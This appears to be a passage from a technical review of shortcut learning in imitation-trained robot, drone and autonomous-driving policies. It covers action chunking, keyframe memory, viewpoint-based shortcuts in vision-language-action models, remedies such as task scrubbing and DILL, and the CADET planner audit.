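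The model with short chunks also scored much lower on the task, although shortening the chunks hardly affected the oracle. A model trained on 50-action chunks that executed only 10 actions before replanning still clearly beat one trained on 10-action chunks, so the benefit of long chunks must come partly from what the network learns, not just from how long the robot follows each plan. A plausible reason is that continuing the last movement predicts the next few actions well, but predicting as far as the next button requires identifying which button comes next.

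Chunks help for other reasons too. Park and Levine tested them in OCBench, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks with scripted demonstrations that imitate human ones. Models without history failed almost completely when they chose one action at a time, but worked with chunks of 25 actions, possibly because fewer decisions leave fewer chances for errors to build up. Another possible reason is that a demonstrator follows a plan that isn't visible in the current scene, such as grasping a block from the left, and a model that makes a new decision 50 times a second can't stick to one plan.

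Park and Levine found some support for both explanations. A model that chose each action separately, from an observation up to nine steps old, performed well, though not as well as one that used chunks. It made as many decisions as the models that failed, so the number of decisions can't be the whole explanation. When the script drew a new plan at every step, which removed hidden plans from the data, the advantage of chunks shrank but did not disappear.

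A robot can't react while it carries out a chunk of actions. Past-token prediction reduces the need for chunks. With single actions, increasing the history from 2 to 16 observations raised the success rate from 2% to 81% on long-horizon Square and from 5% to 51% on Transport.

### Teaching the network the right answer

An obvious remedy for a network that uses past observations poorly is to train it to extract the information that matters. Sobol Mark and colleagues tested the most favourable version of this remedy on the fixed-password task. During training, the image encoder also had to predict the true number of buttons pressed so far, which is all the robot needs to remember.

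The encoder got better at this on new expert demonstrations, but on the robot's own runs its accuracy fell from 86% to 18%, close to the 14% expected from guessing among seven counts. The task score, which is the share of the seven digits that are correct, fell from 55.5% to 19.0%. One miscount can make later digits wrong too. A robot that presses 1 four times instead of three and then continues correctly enters 1111213, which has only three digits in the right place.

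The extra training had evidently strengthened cues that indicate the count only when an expert is in control. Sobol Mark and colleagues conclude that the limiting factor is how many of the possible histories the training data covers, not the network's design or its loss function. If a robot remembers five moments, and at each it could have been in any of ten distinguishable situations, there are 100,000 possible histories. A few hundred demonstrations, nearly all of them smooth and successful, contain a small fraction of these, and a robot that fumbles a grasp soon has a history unlike any in the demonstrations.

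The password experiment rules out one remedy but doesn't vary coverage. A test on a real robot comes closer to varying it. The task was to replace the mug in a coffee machine with another one, and five people with different habits recorded 900 demonstrations. Trained on 200 of them, a model with plain history succeeded 5% of the time. Adding demonstrations made it worse at first, but with enough of them it caught up with the researchers' method, which had reached 60% with only 200 demonstrations.

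### Remembering only the key moments

That method, Big Picture Policies (BPP), reduces the number of possible histories instead of collecting more data. The model receives the current observation and a few keyframes, which are images from moments when something important happened, such as a drawer opening. If two keyframes are enough, the 100,000 possible histories in the example become 100. A robot that misses the sugar three times before getting a spoonful into the coffee has the same keyframes as one that succeeds on the first try.

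BPP selects keyframes by meaning, unlike the driving experiments, which looked for sudden changes in the expert's action. Once a second, a general-purpose vision-language model answers a yes-or-no question written for the task, such as whether the hand has just picked up a mug. A moment becomes a keyframe when the answer changes from no to yes. Each answer takes three to five seconds, so the researchers hide keyframes from the last three seconds during training.

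They tested BPP on a real two-armed robot with 200 to 250 demonstrations per task.

| Task | Current observation | Plain history | History and past-token prediction | Keyframes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find a key in six drawers | 11.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 33.3% |
| Move two handfuls of marshmallows | 40.0% | 25.0% | 35.0% | 65.0% |
| Swap a mug | 0.0% | 5.0% | 40.0% | 60.0% |
| Sort and restack three pieces | 6.5% | 21.0% | 52.0% | 56.0% |

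The last row shows the average share of the task completed. Only 2 of 18 runs with keyframes finished that task, the same number as with past-token prediction.

When given plain history, the robot sometimes made the motion of dropping marshmallows with an empty hand, or tried to grasp again after it had already succeeded. It was replaying the demonstrations regardless of what was in front of it.

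Past-token prediction helped where past movements reveal the state of the task. A network has to encode which puzzle pieces the robot has placed in order to reconstruct how the robot moved them. But an arm pulls back from a drawer in the same way whether the drawer was empty or the grasp failed, so reconstructing that movement doesn't help the robot keep track of its search.

BPP still requires a person to choose which events matter for each task. Its vision-language model sometimes misclassified an empty hand as a successful scoop, and its slow answers caused errors when the mug task required a decision soon after a grasp. With perfect keyframes, success on the mug task rose from 60% to 70%.

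Dashora, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Workspace Models*, found that keyframes can also make a model brittle in a new way. They gave a model perfectly timed keyframes in both training and use, and it still made mistakes. Randomly shifting the timing of the training keyframes improved it considerably, but very large shifts made it worse again. Perfect timing had apparently given the model too narrow a range of remembered images, a smaller version of the coverage problem.

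Their alternative uses vision-language models only during training, to mark the events and image regions that matter. An encoder learns to compress the whole history into a short list of numbers from which a second network can rebuild those regions. The researchers then freeze the encoder and train the robot's controller on its output. On three simulated tasks and one real one, this method succeeded 91.5% of the time on average, compared with 66.8% for a keyframe method modelled on BPP. It took about 50 milliseconds to plan each chunk, while the keyframe method took at least 200.

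This success complicates the lesson of the password experiment, because here too an encoder learned to recover the relevant past from demonstrations. This encoder reconstructed images of events instead of outputting a count, and it started from features that another network had learned on general images. Either difference might matter, but nobody has compared the two approaches on the same task.

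Dashora and colleagues also sorted the failures in simulation into errors of memory and errors of control. When the robot had to lift a bar at its centre of mass, which it could find only by trying once, every failure with plain history was an error of control, meaning the robot remembered correctly but carried out the movement badly. On the drawer task, the failures were split evenly between the two types. When the robot had to count five cubes into a bowl, all the failures were errors of memory.

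### Unlimited demonstrations

A shortage of demonstrations does not fully explain the problem. Park and Levine tested this in OCBench, which runs fast enough to supply new demonstrations throughout training. They generated 25,000 for every 100,000 training steps and discarded the old ones, so the model could not overfit to a fixed set. Giving the model the previous 24 time steps lowered its loss and brought its actions closer to the demonstrator's, but it still performed worse when it controlled the robot.

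They offer two explanations and do not choose between them. The model may have learned to repeat the previous action, as in causal confusion, or a longer input may give the robot more ways to end up in a situation unlike the training data.

The result is compatible with the coverage account, but it shows that adding data does not necessarily add coverage. OCBench's scripted demonstrations include some mistakes and recoveries, but their paths are deliberately narrow, like those of human demonstrators. A million more paths from the same script may still not include the histories that an error-prone learner produces. Spencer and colleagues' ratio C can therefore stay very large, or infinite, however large the sample. The extra mug demonstrations may have helped because five people with different habits recorded them. Researchers could test coverage directly by using OCBench to vary the spread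 of demonstrations while keeping the amount of data fixed.

Park and Levine also found that models trained on 10,000 demonstrations did slightly but significantly better than models trained on 30,000 or 50,000 from the same source. Networks four times as large showed the same pattern. Codevilla and colleagues saw a similar effect in driving and attributed it to data that grew in volume but not in variety. Coverage explains Park and Levine's result less well, because the larger samples should have covered at least as much as the smaller one. Park and Levine suggest that a model that overfits follows the nearest demonstration more closely and therefore strays less. They have not tested this directly, and the models in this comparison had no history.

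The form of the inputs affected success rates even with unlimited data. When Park and Levine multiplied the position coordinates by 10 or by 0.1, the information stayed the same and the training losses were almost identical, but success rates differed substantially. Like the amplified shortcuts in image classification, this shows that which of several equally good rules a network learns depends on how its inputs are scaled.

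*MOON* (2026), a study of simulated robots that follow spoken-style directions through buildings, bears on the choice between Park and Levine's two explanations. It ran each of four trained navigation models twice from the same position, once with its visual history and once with the history erased. Erasing the history cut the success rate from 76.0% to 48.3% while the robot was on the right route, but raised it from 13.7% to 28.6% just after the robot had strayed.

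At that point a robot nearly always has to turn. After a step forward, a program that knew the shortest path continued without turning in only 1.9% of cases. The models did so in 48.1% of cases with their history and 10.9% without it. The harm depended surprisingly little on what the history contained, although this behavior looks like copying. Later in a detour, keeping the history lowered the success rate by 13.2 percentage points. Replacing it with a history from another building still lowered success by 12.5 points, and replacing it with noise lowered it by 7.7.

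Noise contains no previous movement to copy, so copying can't explain all of the harm. The harm also grew as the history got longer. Both findings fit the explanation that a larger input causes harm, although noise may also do harm because it is unlike anything in the training data.

### A copied input inside the label

Guo and colleagues, who train a small network to correct a large fixed model, describe a case in which even perfect coverage would leave the shortcut in place. Their proof is short. Let b be the large model's action, h the action of the person who takes over, and x the images and joint positions. The small network's output Δ should equal h − b, so its error on an example is

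Δ(b, x) − (h − b) = [b + Δ(b, x)] − h

The expression in square brackets is the complete action sent to the robot, denoted f(b, x). Because the small network receives b, it can add or subtract b in its output. Each correction Δ therefore corresponds to exactly one complete policy f = b + Δ, and vice versa, with the same error on every example. Finding the best correction is thus the same problem as cloning the person's whole action from scratch.

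In the copycat problem, the previous action happens to predict the next one, and recordings of sudden changes weaken that correlation. Here −b is a term in the label, so copying it is correct in every possible recording. A policy cloned from the person could still work well with enough data and a large enough network.

When the small network received b in the soft-pad task, many attempts failed in a similar way, with the gripper hovering over the target and making small movements back and forth until time ran out. Without b, the network could in principle still infer it from the images, as the large model did, but that is much harder than copying a number.

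Guo and colleagues also tested this remedy on a real robot that had to push three kinds of plug into sockets. The large model succeeded in 10% of attempts. With two hours of takeovers, the correction network raised this to 53.3%. Adding the same takeovers to the large model's training data and retraining it raised the success rate to 20%. Each figure comes from only 30 attempts.

### A shortcut that moves to another input

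Withholding an input works less well when another input carries nearly the same information. Lee (2026), in *Aero-VPA*, trained a drone controller on about 5.5 million frames of expert flight through simulated forests. The controller received a colour and depth image, the next waypoint, the drone's measured motion and the last velocity command. On held-out expert flights, its commands typically differed from the expert's by 0.02 m/s, but it failed all 60 of its test missions.

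To find out why, Lee replaced one input at a time with the same input from another frame. Swapping the waypoint or the forest image changed the drone's command by only 0.01 m/s, so the controller barely used either. Swapping the previous command changed the new one by 0.85 m/s and brought it close to the expert's command in the other frame. The expert's successive commands differ by only about 0.02 m/s, so even with a memory of one command, the controller could get almost no error on recorded flights by repeating it.

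Lee then trained a version without the last command as an input. It copied the measured velocity instead, and swapping that input changed its command by 1.17 m/s. This version also failed all 60 missions, although its error on the expert's flights was again tiny.

DAgger produced the first successes, with the expert taking over whenever a crash seemed likely. The controller completed 21.1% of 180 missions after one round and 12.8% after a second. In a third round, Lee tried withholding one or both of the copied inputs, hiding them at random, and giving more weight to moments of change, but no version completed more than 15.6%. The version without either input no longer copied and responded to the image and the waypoint, but it fitted the expert's flights less well, with a typical error of 0.31 m/s, and completed 13.3%.

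Better coverage was therefore not enough here. Part of the reason may be that the expert knew the position of every tree, while the drone's camera covered only 73 degrees. In 3.7% of frames from its own flights, the expert chose a direction that could not be checked from the camera image. That share rose to 34% in the situations that the first DAgger controller reached, so many of the new labels depended on things the drone could not see, as do labels from all-knowing experts in driving simulators.

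The most effective remedy was a program Lee added outside the network, which stores 15 seconds of depth measurements and changes any command that would bring the drone too close to a remembered obstacle. With the first DAgger controller, the success rate rose from 21.1% to 52.2% and the crash rate fell from 72.2% to 22.2%, but the share of missions that ran out of time rose from 2.8% to 23.3%. All tests were in simulation, with one training run per version.

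## Robot and driving models with language: the scene overrides the words

A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a robot model built on a pretrained vision-language model, which has learned to connect pictures with text. It turns camera images and an instruction, such as "put the spoon on the towel", into movements. If each scene in the training data appears with only one instruction, the model can do well in training by predicting the action from the scene alone.

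In *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025) gave the spoon instruction to three vision-language-action models in a simulator. All three consistently tried to pick up a can of Coke instead. The models' training data contained both tasks, but in separate sub-datasets.

The researchers reproduced the failure on a real robot arm with π0, a widely used vision-language-action (VLA) model. They fine-tuned it on demonstrations of two instructions, with the first filmed from camera position A and the second from position B. When they gave the second instruction with the camera at position A, the robot carried out the first.

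### Low diversity and fragmentation

The three models tested in simulation had been trained on Open X-Embodiment (OXE), a public collection of more than a million robot recordings. Many vision-language models are trained on fewer images than that, so Xing and colleagues looked for the fault in how the collection is put together rather than in its size. They examined 27 of its sub-datasets, which different teams had recorded in different places and on different robots.

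To compare recordings, they used pretrained networks to turn the first image of each one into a list of numbers, scaled to length 1. The diversity of a sub-dataset is then

diversity = 1 / average of exp(−t‖p − q‖²)

where p and q are the lists for two recordings from that sub-dataset, and t sets how close two images must be to count as similar. With t = 20, identical images contribute 1 to the average, and images at a distance of 0.5 contribute 0.007. A sub-dataset of near-copies therefore has a diversity close to 1, and a varied one a much higher value. The same formula applied to pairs from different sub-datasets measures the disparity between them.

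The OXE sub-datasets were far less diverse than common image collections. Even DROID, a recent robot dataset designed for variety, was several orders of magnitude less diverse than those collections. The sub-datasets also hardly overlapped, which Xing and colleagues call fragmentation. Only 165 of the 182,158 tasks occurred in more than one sub-dataset.

Some sub-datasets are also fragmented internally. In one, human activity changed the background when the tasks changed, so the background indicated the task. In another, only the lighting changed, occasionally and independently of the task, so no shortcut arose.

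### How much the scene reveals about the task

Let u stand for what the robot needs to know, such as the instruction and the object's position, and v for what it doesn't, such as the viewpoint. Xing and colleagues measure the link between them with normalised mutual information, which is 0 if u and v are unrelated and 1 if each determines the other. Suppose there are two sub-datasets of equal size that share no tasks and no viewpoints, and that u and v are independent within each. The link is then

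4 / (C + 4)

where C adds up the entropies, in bits, of u and v in both sub-datasets. With one task and one viewpoint in each, C is 0 and the link is 1. With four equally common tasks and four equally common viewpoints in each, every entropy is 2 bits, C is 8 and the link falls to 0.33.

This fall is partly an effect of the normalisation, because the mutual information before normalisation is one bit in both cases. The viewpoint still shows exactly which sub-dataset a recording comes from, but it now narrows eight tasks down to four, so the model needs the instruction to choose among those four. The model could still use the viewpoint to choose between the two groups of tasks.

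Filming the same objects with different cameras weakens the link between viewpoint and task. Suppose each of two cameras films its own object in half of its recordings and a shared third object in the other half. The viewpoint then gives only half a bit of information about the task, and the normalised link is 0.4. If both cameras film all the objects equally often, the link is zero.

Xing and colleagues add that in OXE, the images differ more between sub-datasets than the instructions do, since most instructions are variations on picking, placing, opening and closing. This makes the scene an easier cue for a model to use than the instruction.

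### When more data helps

The experiments used LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm. Models were trained on pairs of sub-datasets, each with its own range of viewpoints and object positions, then tested with the viewpoints of one and the object positions of the other. The models were π0, a smaller VLA called MiniVLA, and Diffusion Policy, which receives no instruction.

Widening the range of viewpoints within each sub-dataset, or moving the two ranges closer together, reduced shortcut use in all three models, and each went from no successes to some. The models stopped doing the wrong task before they learned to do the right one, so a model can improve while its success rate is still zero. More varied object positions helped the two VLAs but not Diffusion Policy, probably because it had no instruction to rely on instead.

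More variety can also hurt performance. When the researchers raised the number of viewpoints from two to ten but gave each task its own viewpoint, the viewpoint alone identified the task, and MiniVLA's success on swapped pairs fell to zero.

The real-robot experiments tested two ways of connecting the sub-datasets. The shortcut score is a human rating of how far the robot carried out the task associated with the camera position.

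| Training data for π0 | Shortcut score | Success on swapped pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Each camera films its own object | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Third object added, filmed by both cameras | 0 | 0.75 |
| Artificial images added from the other camera's position | 0.15 | 0.55 |

The third object worked best, even though the robot had still never seen the first object from camera B or the second from camera A. The training data therefore doesn't always need to cover every combination of object and camera, since a model can learn from one shared object that the viewpoint doesn't matter. The artificial images did supply the missing combinations but helped less, perhaps because generated views contain errors. The experiments were small, and Xing and colleagues did not try either remedy on the whole of OXE or identify which shortcuts models learn from it.

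*Fidelity-Aware Data Composition for Robust Robot Generalization* (Tong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) examines how much artificial data to add to real robot demonstrations. The researchers generated copies of robot videos with new backgrounds and lighting but the same movements, and found that robustness did not rise steadily with the share of copies. Too large a share can leave the real demonstrations with too little influence on training.

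Their method chooses the share before training. It turns the images into features, finds the direction in which these vary most, and divides the absolute mean along that direction by the standard deviation. It then picks the mixture with the highest ratio below the point where the ratio collapses. Tong and colleagues report that this raised success under unfamiliar conditions by more than 54% for π0 and Diffusion Policy. But the ratio doesn't distinguish features of the task from features of the background, and they checked its link with robustness mainly in open-loop tests of cloth folding.

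### The same data, different models

Fragmented data do not produce the same shortcut in every model. In *When Listening Becomes Easier*, Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026) trained several VLAs on the same two LIBERO tasks, each filmed from a different viewpoint, and swapped the viewpoints at test time. They counted a trial as a shortcut if the gripper first closed nearer to the wrong bowl.

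With the viewpoints far apart, π0 took the shortcut in 99% of swapped tests, while SmolVLA, a much smaller model, never did. When the researchers replaced only SmolVLA's vision-language model with its predecessor, the rate rose to 45%. A version built on Qwen2.5-VL, which scored best on general tests among the vision-language models they compared, was also prone to the shortcut.

SmolVLA still succeeded in only 10% of the swapped tests, so a model can fail under a new combination without doing the wrong task. It did take the shortcut in 27.5% of tests on a real robot, where both the colour of a cup and the background indicated the task.

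To find where the models differed, Gerigk and colleagues compared each model's internal state in a swapped test with its average states for the two training pairs. They then blocked one source of information at a time, layer by layer. In the early layers, the images shifted the state towards the task paired with the viewpoint in training. In SmolVLA, the instruction shifted it back in later layers, but in the models prone to the shortcut this correction was weak or in the wrong direction.

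### Scrubbing the visual cue

Their remedy, task scrubbing, makes the image less useful for identifying the task. During training, an extra classifier learns to identify the task from the image features, while the features change to make this harder. The model can still identify the task from the instruction. Wen and colleagues used a similar adversary against copied actions.

The table gives LIBERO results with the viewpoints far apart, before and after scrubbing.

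| Model | Success, swapped pairs | Shortcut rate | Success, training pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA | 10% → 73% | 0% → 0% | 62% → 74% |
| MiniVLA | 0% → 26% | 100% → 0% | 50% → 44% |
| π0 | 0% → 48% | 99% → 0% | 70% → 69% |
| π0.5 | 0% → 28% | 100% → 28% | 66% → 45% |

The averages for π0.5, the successor of π0, combine runs with different outcomes. Scrubbing worked in two of three training runs, but in the third the shortcut rate stayed near 90%. In a second simulator, where the background colour indicated the task, π0.5 with scrubbing improved to 39% on swapped pairs but fell from 97% to 57% on the training pairs. On the real robot, scrubbing raised SmolVLA's success from 47.5% to 92.5% when both cup and background were misleading. This comparison used one trained model per condition.

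After training with scrubbing, a simple classifier could still predict the task from the image features, so the cue was still there. Gerigk and colleagues think the constant changes to those features during training make them an unreliable signal, so the model learns to use the instruction. Penalising attention to the image worked less well. It made the instruction dominate the attention of every model tested, but π0 still took the shortcut in 68% of swapped tests.

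The method needs a task label for every demonstration, and nobody has tested it with more than two tasks at a time. Its strength also has to be tuned for each model, which the researchers did partly by measuring success on swapped pairs. An engineer who doesn't yet know which cue is misleading has no such test to tune on.

### Predicting a future without the background

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead*, separate the task from its appearance before they train the robot model. Their method, DILL, starts with two video encoders:

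1. The task encoder learns to give similar outputs for the same clip under different viewpoints, backgrounds, lighting and camera noise.
2. The appearance encoder learns to give similar outputs for different clips altered in the same way.
3. A further loss discourages the two outputs from carrying the same information.

The robot model then learns to predict both the action and the task encoder's output for the next stretch of video. Another loss keeps the model's description of the current scene separate from the appearance encoder's output. The robot doesn't need either encoder after training.

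Kim and colleagues tested this on two groups of five LIBERO tasks, one filmed only from the left and the other only from the right. At test time they swapped the sides and counted how often the robot did a task from the wrong group.

| Training | Success, training pairs | Success, swapped pairs | Shortcut rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning | 68% | 0% | 73% |
| Cloning with altered images added | 82% | 2% | 69% |
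| Predicting the future, appearance included | 76% | 0% | 65% |
| Separated features, no prediction | 50% | 62% | 3% |
| DILL | 66% | 58% | 5% |

Each sub-dataset had five tasks and a 15-degree range of viewpoints, but the cloned model still used the viewpoint to choose between sub-datasets. Variety within sub-datasets is therefore not always enough if they don't overlap. Adding altered images to ordinary cloning hardly helped.

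The table also suggests that prediction matters less than the method's name implies. Separating the task from its appearance removed the shortcut even without prediction, while predicting a future that included appearance did not remove it. Prediction mainly restored success on the training pairs. Tests on a real robot gave a similar result. With swapped viewpoints, success rose from 29.7% with cloning to 80.2% with DILL, and to 83.3% with a version that used current task features instead of future ones.

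Kim and colleagues also tested DILL on LIBERO-Plus, a benchmark that repeats LIBERO tasks under changed conditions. All models received only a third-person camera image. Averaged over changes to the camera, lighting, background and image noise, DILL succeeded 69.1% of the time and OpenVLA-OFT, the next best model, 57.7%. DILL's lead came mostly from camera changes, where it scored 68.4% and OpenVLA-OFT 10.4%. OpenVLA-OFT did better on unchanged tasks (95.3% against 81.6%) and with new backgrounds (93.6% against 70.0%).

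DILL was not trained on images from LIBERO-Plus, but its encoders were trained on the same four kinds of change. That training alone does not explain the result, since a cloned model trained on the same altered images averaged 38.2%. On the real robot, DILL also did better than cloning (82.0% against 64.0%) under shadows, moving backgrounds and clutter, which its encoders were not trained on.

### Comparing the scene with and without the object

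Both of these remedies require retraining. Wu, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Contrastive Decoding for Robotic Foundation Models*, leave the model unchanged and correct its output. At each step, the model predicts the action twice, once from the camera image and once from a copy in which a program has painted over the target object. The corrected probability of an action is proportional to

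P(action | image) × [P(action | image) / P(action | image without object)]^α

where α sets the strength of the correction. Suppose the model gives "move left" a probability of 0.6 and "move right" 0.4. Without the object, it gives them 0.8 and 0.2. The background therefore favours left, while the object makes right more likely. With α = 1, the two actions score 0.45 and 0.8, which become probabilities of 0.36 and 0.64, and the robot moves right.

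On nine simulated tasks, average success rose from 63.9% to 69.6% for π0, from 16.8% to 25.3% for OpenVLA, and from 13.8% to 17.9% for Octo, an older model. Wu and colleagues report a gain of 108% over π0 on a real robot. Not every task improved, and Octo's success at closing a drawer fell from 31% to 21%.

If a model relies so heavily on the scene that hiding the object makes no difference, the ratio in the formula is 1 and the correction does nothing. The method also needs a person or a separate detection program to identify the target object at the start, so part of interpreting the instruction happens outside the robot model.

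### GPT-6 Astra on selected tasks

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose model, has since scored far higher on some LIBERO-Plus tasks with no change to its weights. Guo and colleagues, who developed the small correction network for large robot models, tested it. GPT-6 Astra names a target position for the gripper, and a program moves the arm there.

When the robot went wrong, a person took over. The program's next prompt then included the model's last output and the robot's state before and after the takeover. Two or three takeovers often prevented most repeats of a failure. The success rate for putting a mug into a microwave rose from 94.8% to 99.6%.

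Guo and colleagues chose this task and two others because π0.5 did especially badly on them when the camera or the robot's starting pose changed. GPT-6 Astra scored 94.8% before any takeovers, so the changed images still contained enough information to do the task. The result also shows that a model can cope with a new camera position without fine-tuning on robot demonstrations of that task, the stage at which π0 learned to link viewpoints with instructions.

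The result doesn't show whether GPT-6 Astra is free of shortcuts. The test changed the camera and the starting pose but included no instruction that conflicted with the task the scene suggested, so a model could succeed while ignoring the instructions. Guo and colleagues cite LIBERO-Plus's finding that VLAs are largely insensitive to changes in wording, as one would expect if the models hardly use the instructions. The 99.6% also isn't comparable with DILL's 69.1%, which is an average over four kinds of visual change. A fairer comparison would test GPT-6 Astra on the swapped pairs from the LIBERO experiments.

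### Driving models that explain themselves

Some driving models also produce language as output. They write an explanation before they choose an action, which is meant to tie the action to its real causes. One form of explanation is counterfactual reasoning, which describes what would have happened if something had been different, for example if a pedestrian had waited for the signal.

Oh and Lee (2026) tested the effect of such reasoning in *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason*. They fine-tuned two versions of each of five open vision-language models, with one to seven billion parameters, on 6,661 dashcam videos of accidents and normal driving. Both versions generated a description of the scene, a judgment of whether there was an accident and what had caused it, and then a decision to stop, slow down or keep going. One version also generated a counterfactual question and answer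 before the decision.

The table shows how often each model's decision matched the label, without and with counterfactual reasoning. The last column weights the three kinds of scene by their share of the 1,344 test videos. In half of those videos, the right decision was to keep going.

| Model | "Stop" scenes | "Keep going" scenes | All scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2-1B | 20.4% → 26.2% | 78.0% → 67.2% | 51% → 46% |
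| InternVL2-2B | 17.3% → 26.5% | 83.2% → 78.8% | 52% → 53% |
| InternVL2.5-1B | 20.1% → 27.8% | 74.3% → 73.8% | 49% → 51% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 21.7% → 45.7% | 59.3% → 45.1% | 45% → 43% |
| VideoLLaMA2-7B | 16.9% → 30.0% | 69.7% → 53.8% | 46% → 42% |

Every model got better at stopping and worse at driving on. Overall accuracy rose slightly in two models and fell in three. None did much better than always driving on, which would be right half the time. The shift towards stopping persisted when Oh and Lee trained two of the models further with rewards for correct answers.

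Counterfactual reasoning barely shifted Qwen2.5-VL-3B's visual attention towards the object that caused an accident, which suggests that it did little to help the model find the cause. Oh and Lee measured which parts of the image influenced the words naming road users, and compared them with that object's position. For the model's decisions, the overlap was 19.8% without counterfactual reasoning and 19.9% with it.

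Researchers hid parts of the video before the collision and counted how often people and models changed their decisions. People changed their decisions mostly when the cause of the accident was hidden. Qwen2.5-VL-3B with counterfactual reasoning changed its decision in 52.4% of cases when the cause was hidden, 54.6% when an irrelevant object was hidden and 51.9% when only a piece of background was hidden. Without the reasoning, all three figures were about 46%. The other models also changed their decisions about as often whichever part was hidden.

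The model's decisions changed half the time when a patch of background was masked. Some of these changes may have nothing to do with the mask, because the comparison doesn't include a second run on the unaltered video. Either way, decisions this unstable don't support the idea that the model had found the cause.

Oh and Lee describe the reasoning as a linguistic shortcut. The training compares the model's text with a reference text but doesn't link the words to the part of the image they describe. In videos of normal driving, Qwen2.5-VL-3B with counterfactual reasoning wrongly chose to stop or slow down in 69.0% of cases, compared with 25.0% for the version without the reasoning. When the researchers inserted text into the videos, the rate with reasoning was 72.3% for a text about hazards and 78.8% for a harmless one, so the shortcut isn't simply a reaction to alarming words.

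Oh and Lee found similar caution in ordinary driving when they compared, on 5,119 nuScenes samples, planners trained with and without an existing set of counterfactual explanations. Where the human driver had moved at least half a metre sideways, the planner trained without the explanations planned such a movement in 18.9% of cases, and the planner trained with them did so in 5.6%. Because nuScenes is mostly straight driving, planning fewer sideways movements can lower the average path error, which may explain some of the gains that earlier work credited to reasoning.

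A larger vision-language model wrote the study's explanations and labeled the correct decisions, and people who checked 100 of its annotations found serious errors in 14. On the other 86, four of the five models again did worse or no better on "keep going" scenes, while InternVL2.5-1B improved slightly. InternVL2-1B also got worse at stopping, so the pattern was less regular than on the full test set.

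Oh and Lee also say that their findings may not apply to specialised driving models. One such model is Nvidia's Alpamayo-R1, which learns from explanations that trace a decision back to its causes. They cite it among the work that reported better driving from such explanations. Their experiments do not contradict those reports, because they tested neither the model nor that kind of explanation. Better driving would not establish whether the explanation guides the action. Some of Oh and Lee's measures need access to a model's internal probabilities, but the masking test needs only its decisions, so researchers could apply it to Alpamayo-R1 too.

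## When shortcuts become failures on rare events

A shortcut lowers a model's score only in conflict cases, such as a red light with traffic moving around the car, because elsewhere it leads to the right action. Let p be the share of conflict cases in a test, a the model's error rate in ordinary scenes and b its error rate in conflict cases. Its average error is

(1 − p)a + pb

Suppose 1 in 10,000 test scenes is a conflict case. Model A errs in 1.0% of ordinary scenes and in every conflict case, while model B errs in 1.1% of ordinary scenes and 5% of conflict cases. Their average errors are 1.01% and 1.10%, so model A ranks first even though it fails 20 times as often in conflict cases.

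### The odds of seeing a conflict case

A test may contain no conflict cases at all. If engineers draw N scenes independently, the probability of finding none is

(1 − p)ᴺ ≈ e^(−pN)

If conflict cases make up 1 in 10,000 scenes, a test of 10,000 scenes contains one on average but has a 37% chance of containing none. A test needs about 30,000 scenes to have a 95% chance of including at least one conflict case, and about a million scenes to measure the failure rate on 100 of them. If the model follows the shortcut in only half of the conflict cases, a test of 10,000 scenes has a 61% chance of showing no failure.

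These figures are optimistic for driving logs, because neighbouring frames show nearly the same scene. If each conflict lasts ten seconds and the camera records ten frames a second, conflict frames come in runs of 100. If they still make up 1 in 10,000 frames overall, then 10,000 consecutive frames, about 17 minutes of driving, have about a 99% chance of containing no conflict.

Rarity also weakens the pressure on gradient training to give up the shortcut in the first place.

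### Auditing a planner for irrelevant objects

Engineers can create conflict cases by changing one thing in a scene instead of waiting for them to occur, but they have to know which cue to alter. Several of the tests described earlier did this by deleting a stop sign, falsifying the speed or swapping camera positions. If one ordinary scene in 10,000 is a conflict case, a hundred altered scenes supply as many as a million ordinary ones.

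Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CADET*, describe an audit that searches for the cue. It needs no retraining, but it works only on planners that store a separate list of features for each detected object. It has three steps:

1. Delete one object's features, let the planner plan again, and measure how much the path changes. Dividing by the largest such change in the frame gives the object's influence I, between 0 and 1.
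2. Estimate whether the object could physically matter, using ρ = c · max(π, τ) · ω. Here c is the detector's confidence, π is the object's overlap with the corridor ahead of the car, τ rises towards 1 as a collision gets closer in time, and ω is a weight for the type of object.
3. Flag the object if I(1 − ρ) exceeds 0.5. If ρ is 0.6 or more, never flag it.

The full score has another factor, which raises it for objects whose influence varies between environments, such as sun and rain.

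Real recordings don't come with a list of the planner's shortcuts, so the researchers built SpurGen, a set of 400 artificial scenes with a simple planner that brakes for real hazards but also for roadside mailboxes and, in sunny scenes, for billboards. The mailboxes had an average influence of 0.84 and an average ρ of 0.06, which gives a score of 0.79. Vehicles in or entering the car's path were almost as influential, at 0.76, but their average ρ of 0.78 keeps their score low.

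The next table compares the audit with simpler rules. Precision is the share of flagged objects that were shortcuts, recall is the share of shortcuts that the rule flagged, and F1 combines the two.

| Rule for flagging an object | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| High influence | 0.34 | 0.92 | 0.50 |
| Physically implausible | 0.19 | 0.91 | 0.31 |
| Influence varies between environments | 0.11 | 0.20 | 0.14 |
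| CADET | 0.95 | 0.89 | 0.92 |

An object's influence on the planner isn't enough to distinguish a mailbox from a pedestrian. The plausibility rule also flags trees that don't affect the planner. The third rule misses the mailboxes because the planner brakes for them in every kind of weather. The rule would also miss a shortcut that holds throughout the training data.

SpurGen suits the audit well because its shortcut objects are mostly beside the road, where ρ is close to zero. CADET's F1 fell to 0.61 for a planner that relied only weakly on the shortcuts.

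Guo and colleagues also tried deleting the flagged objects while the planner runs. If a repair removes every object with a low ρ, a check that removes the same objects can't change the plan, so the repair automatically gets a perfect score. To avoid this circularity, they tested the planner by inserting a new irrelevant object. Stability rose from 0.82 to 0.97, where 1 means that the plan doesn't change, and the repair removed 13% of the objects. Removing everything implausible scored 0.99 but deleted 67% of the scene.

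### What the audit found in a real planner

The researchers then audited SparseDrive, a public camera-based planner, on 81 frames from nuScenes. Deleting a relevant road user changed the planned path by 0.046 on average, as a fraction of the original plan, while deleting an irrelevant one changed it by 0.005. The first effect was 9.5 times as large as the second (calculated before rounding), so the planner mostly responded to relevant road users. But deleting the most influential irrelevant object in each frame changed the plan by 0.048 on average, about as much as deleting a typical relevant one.

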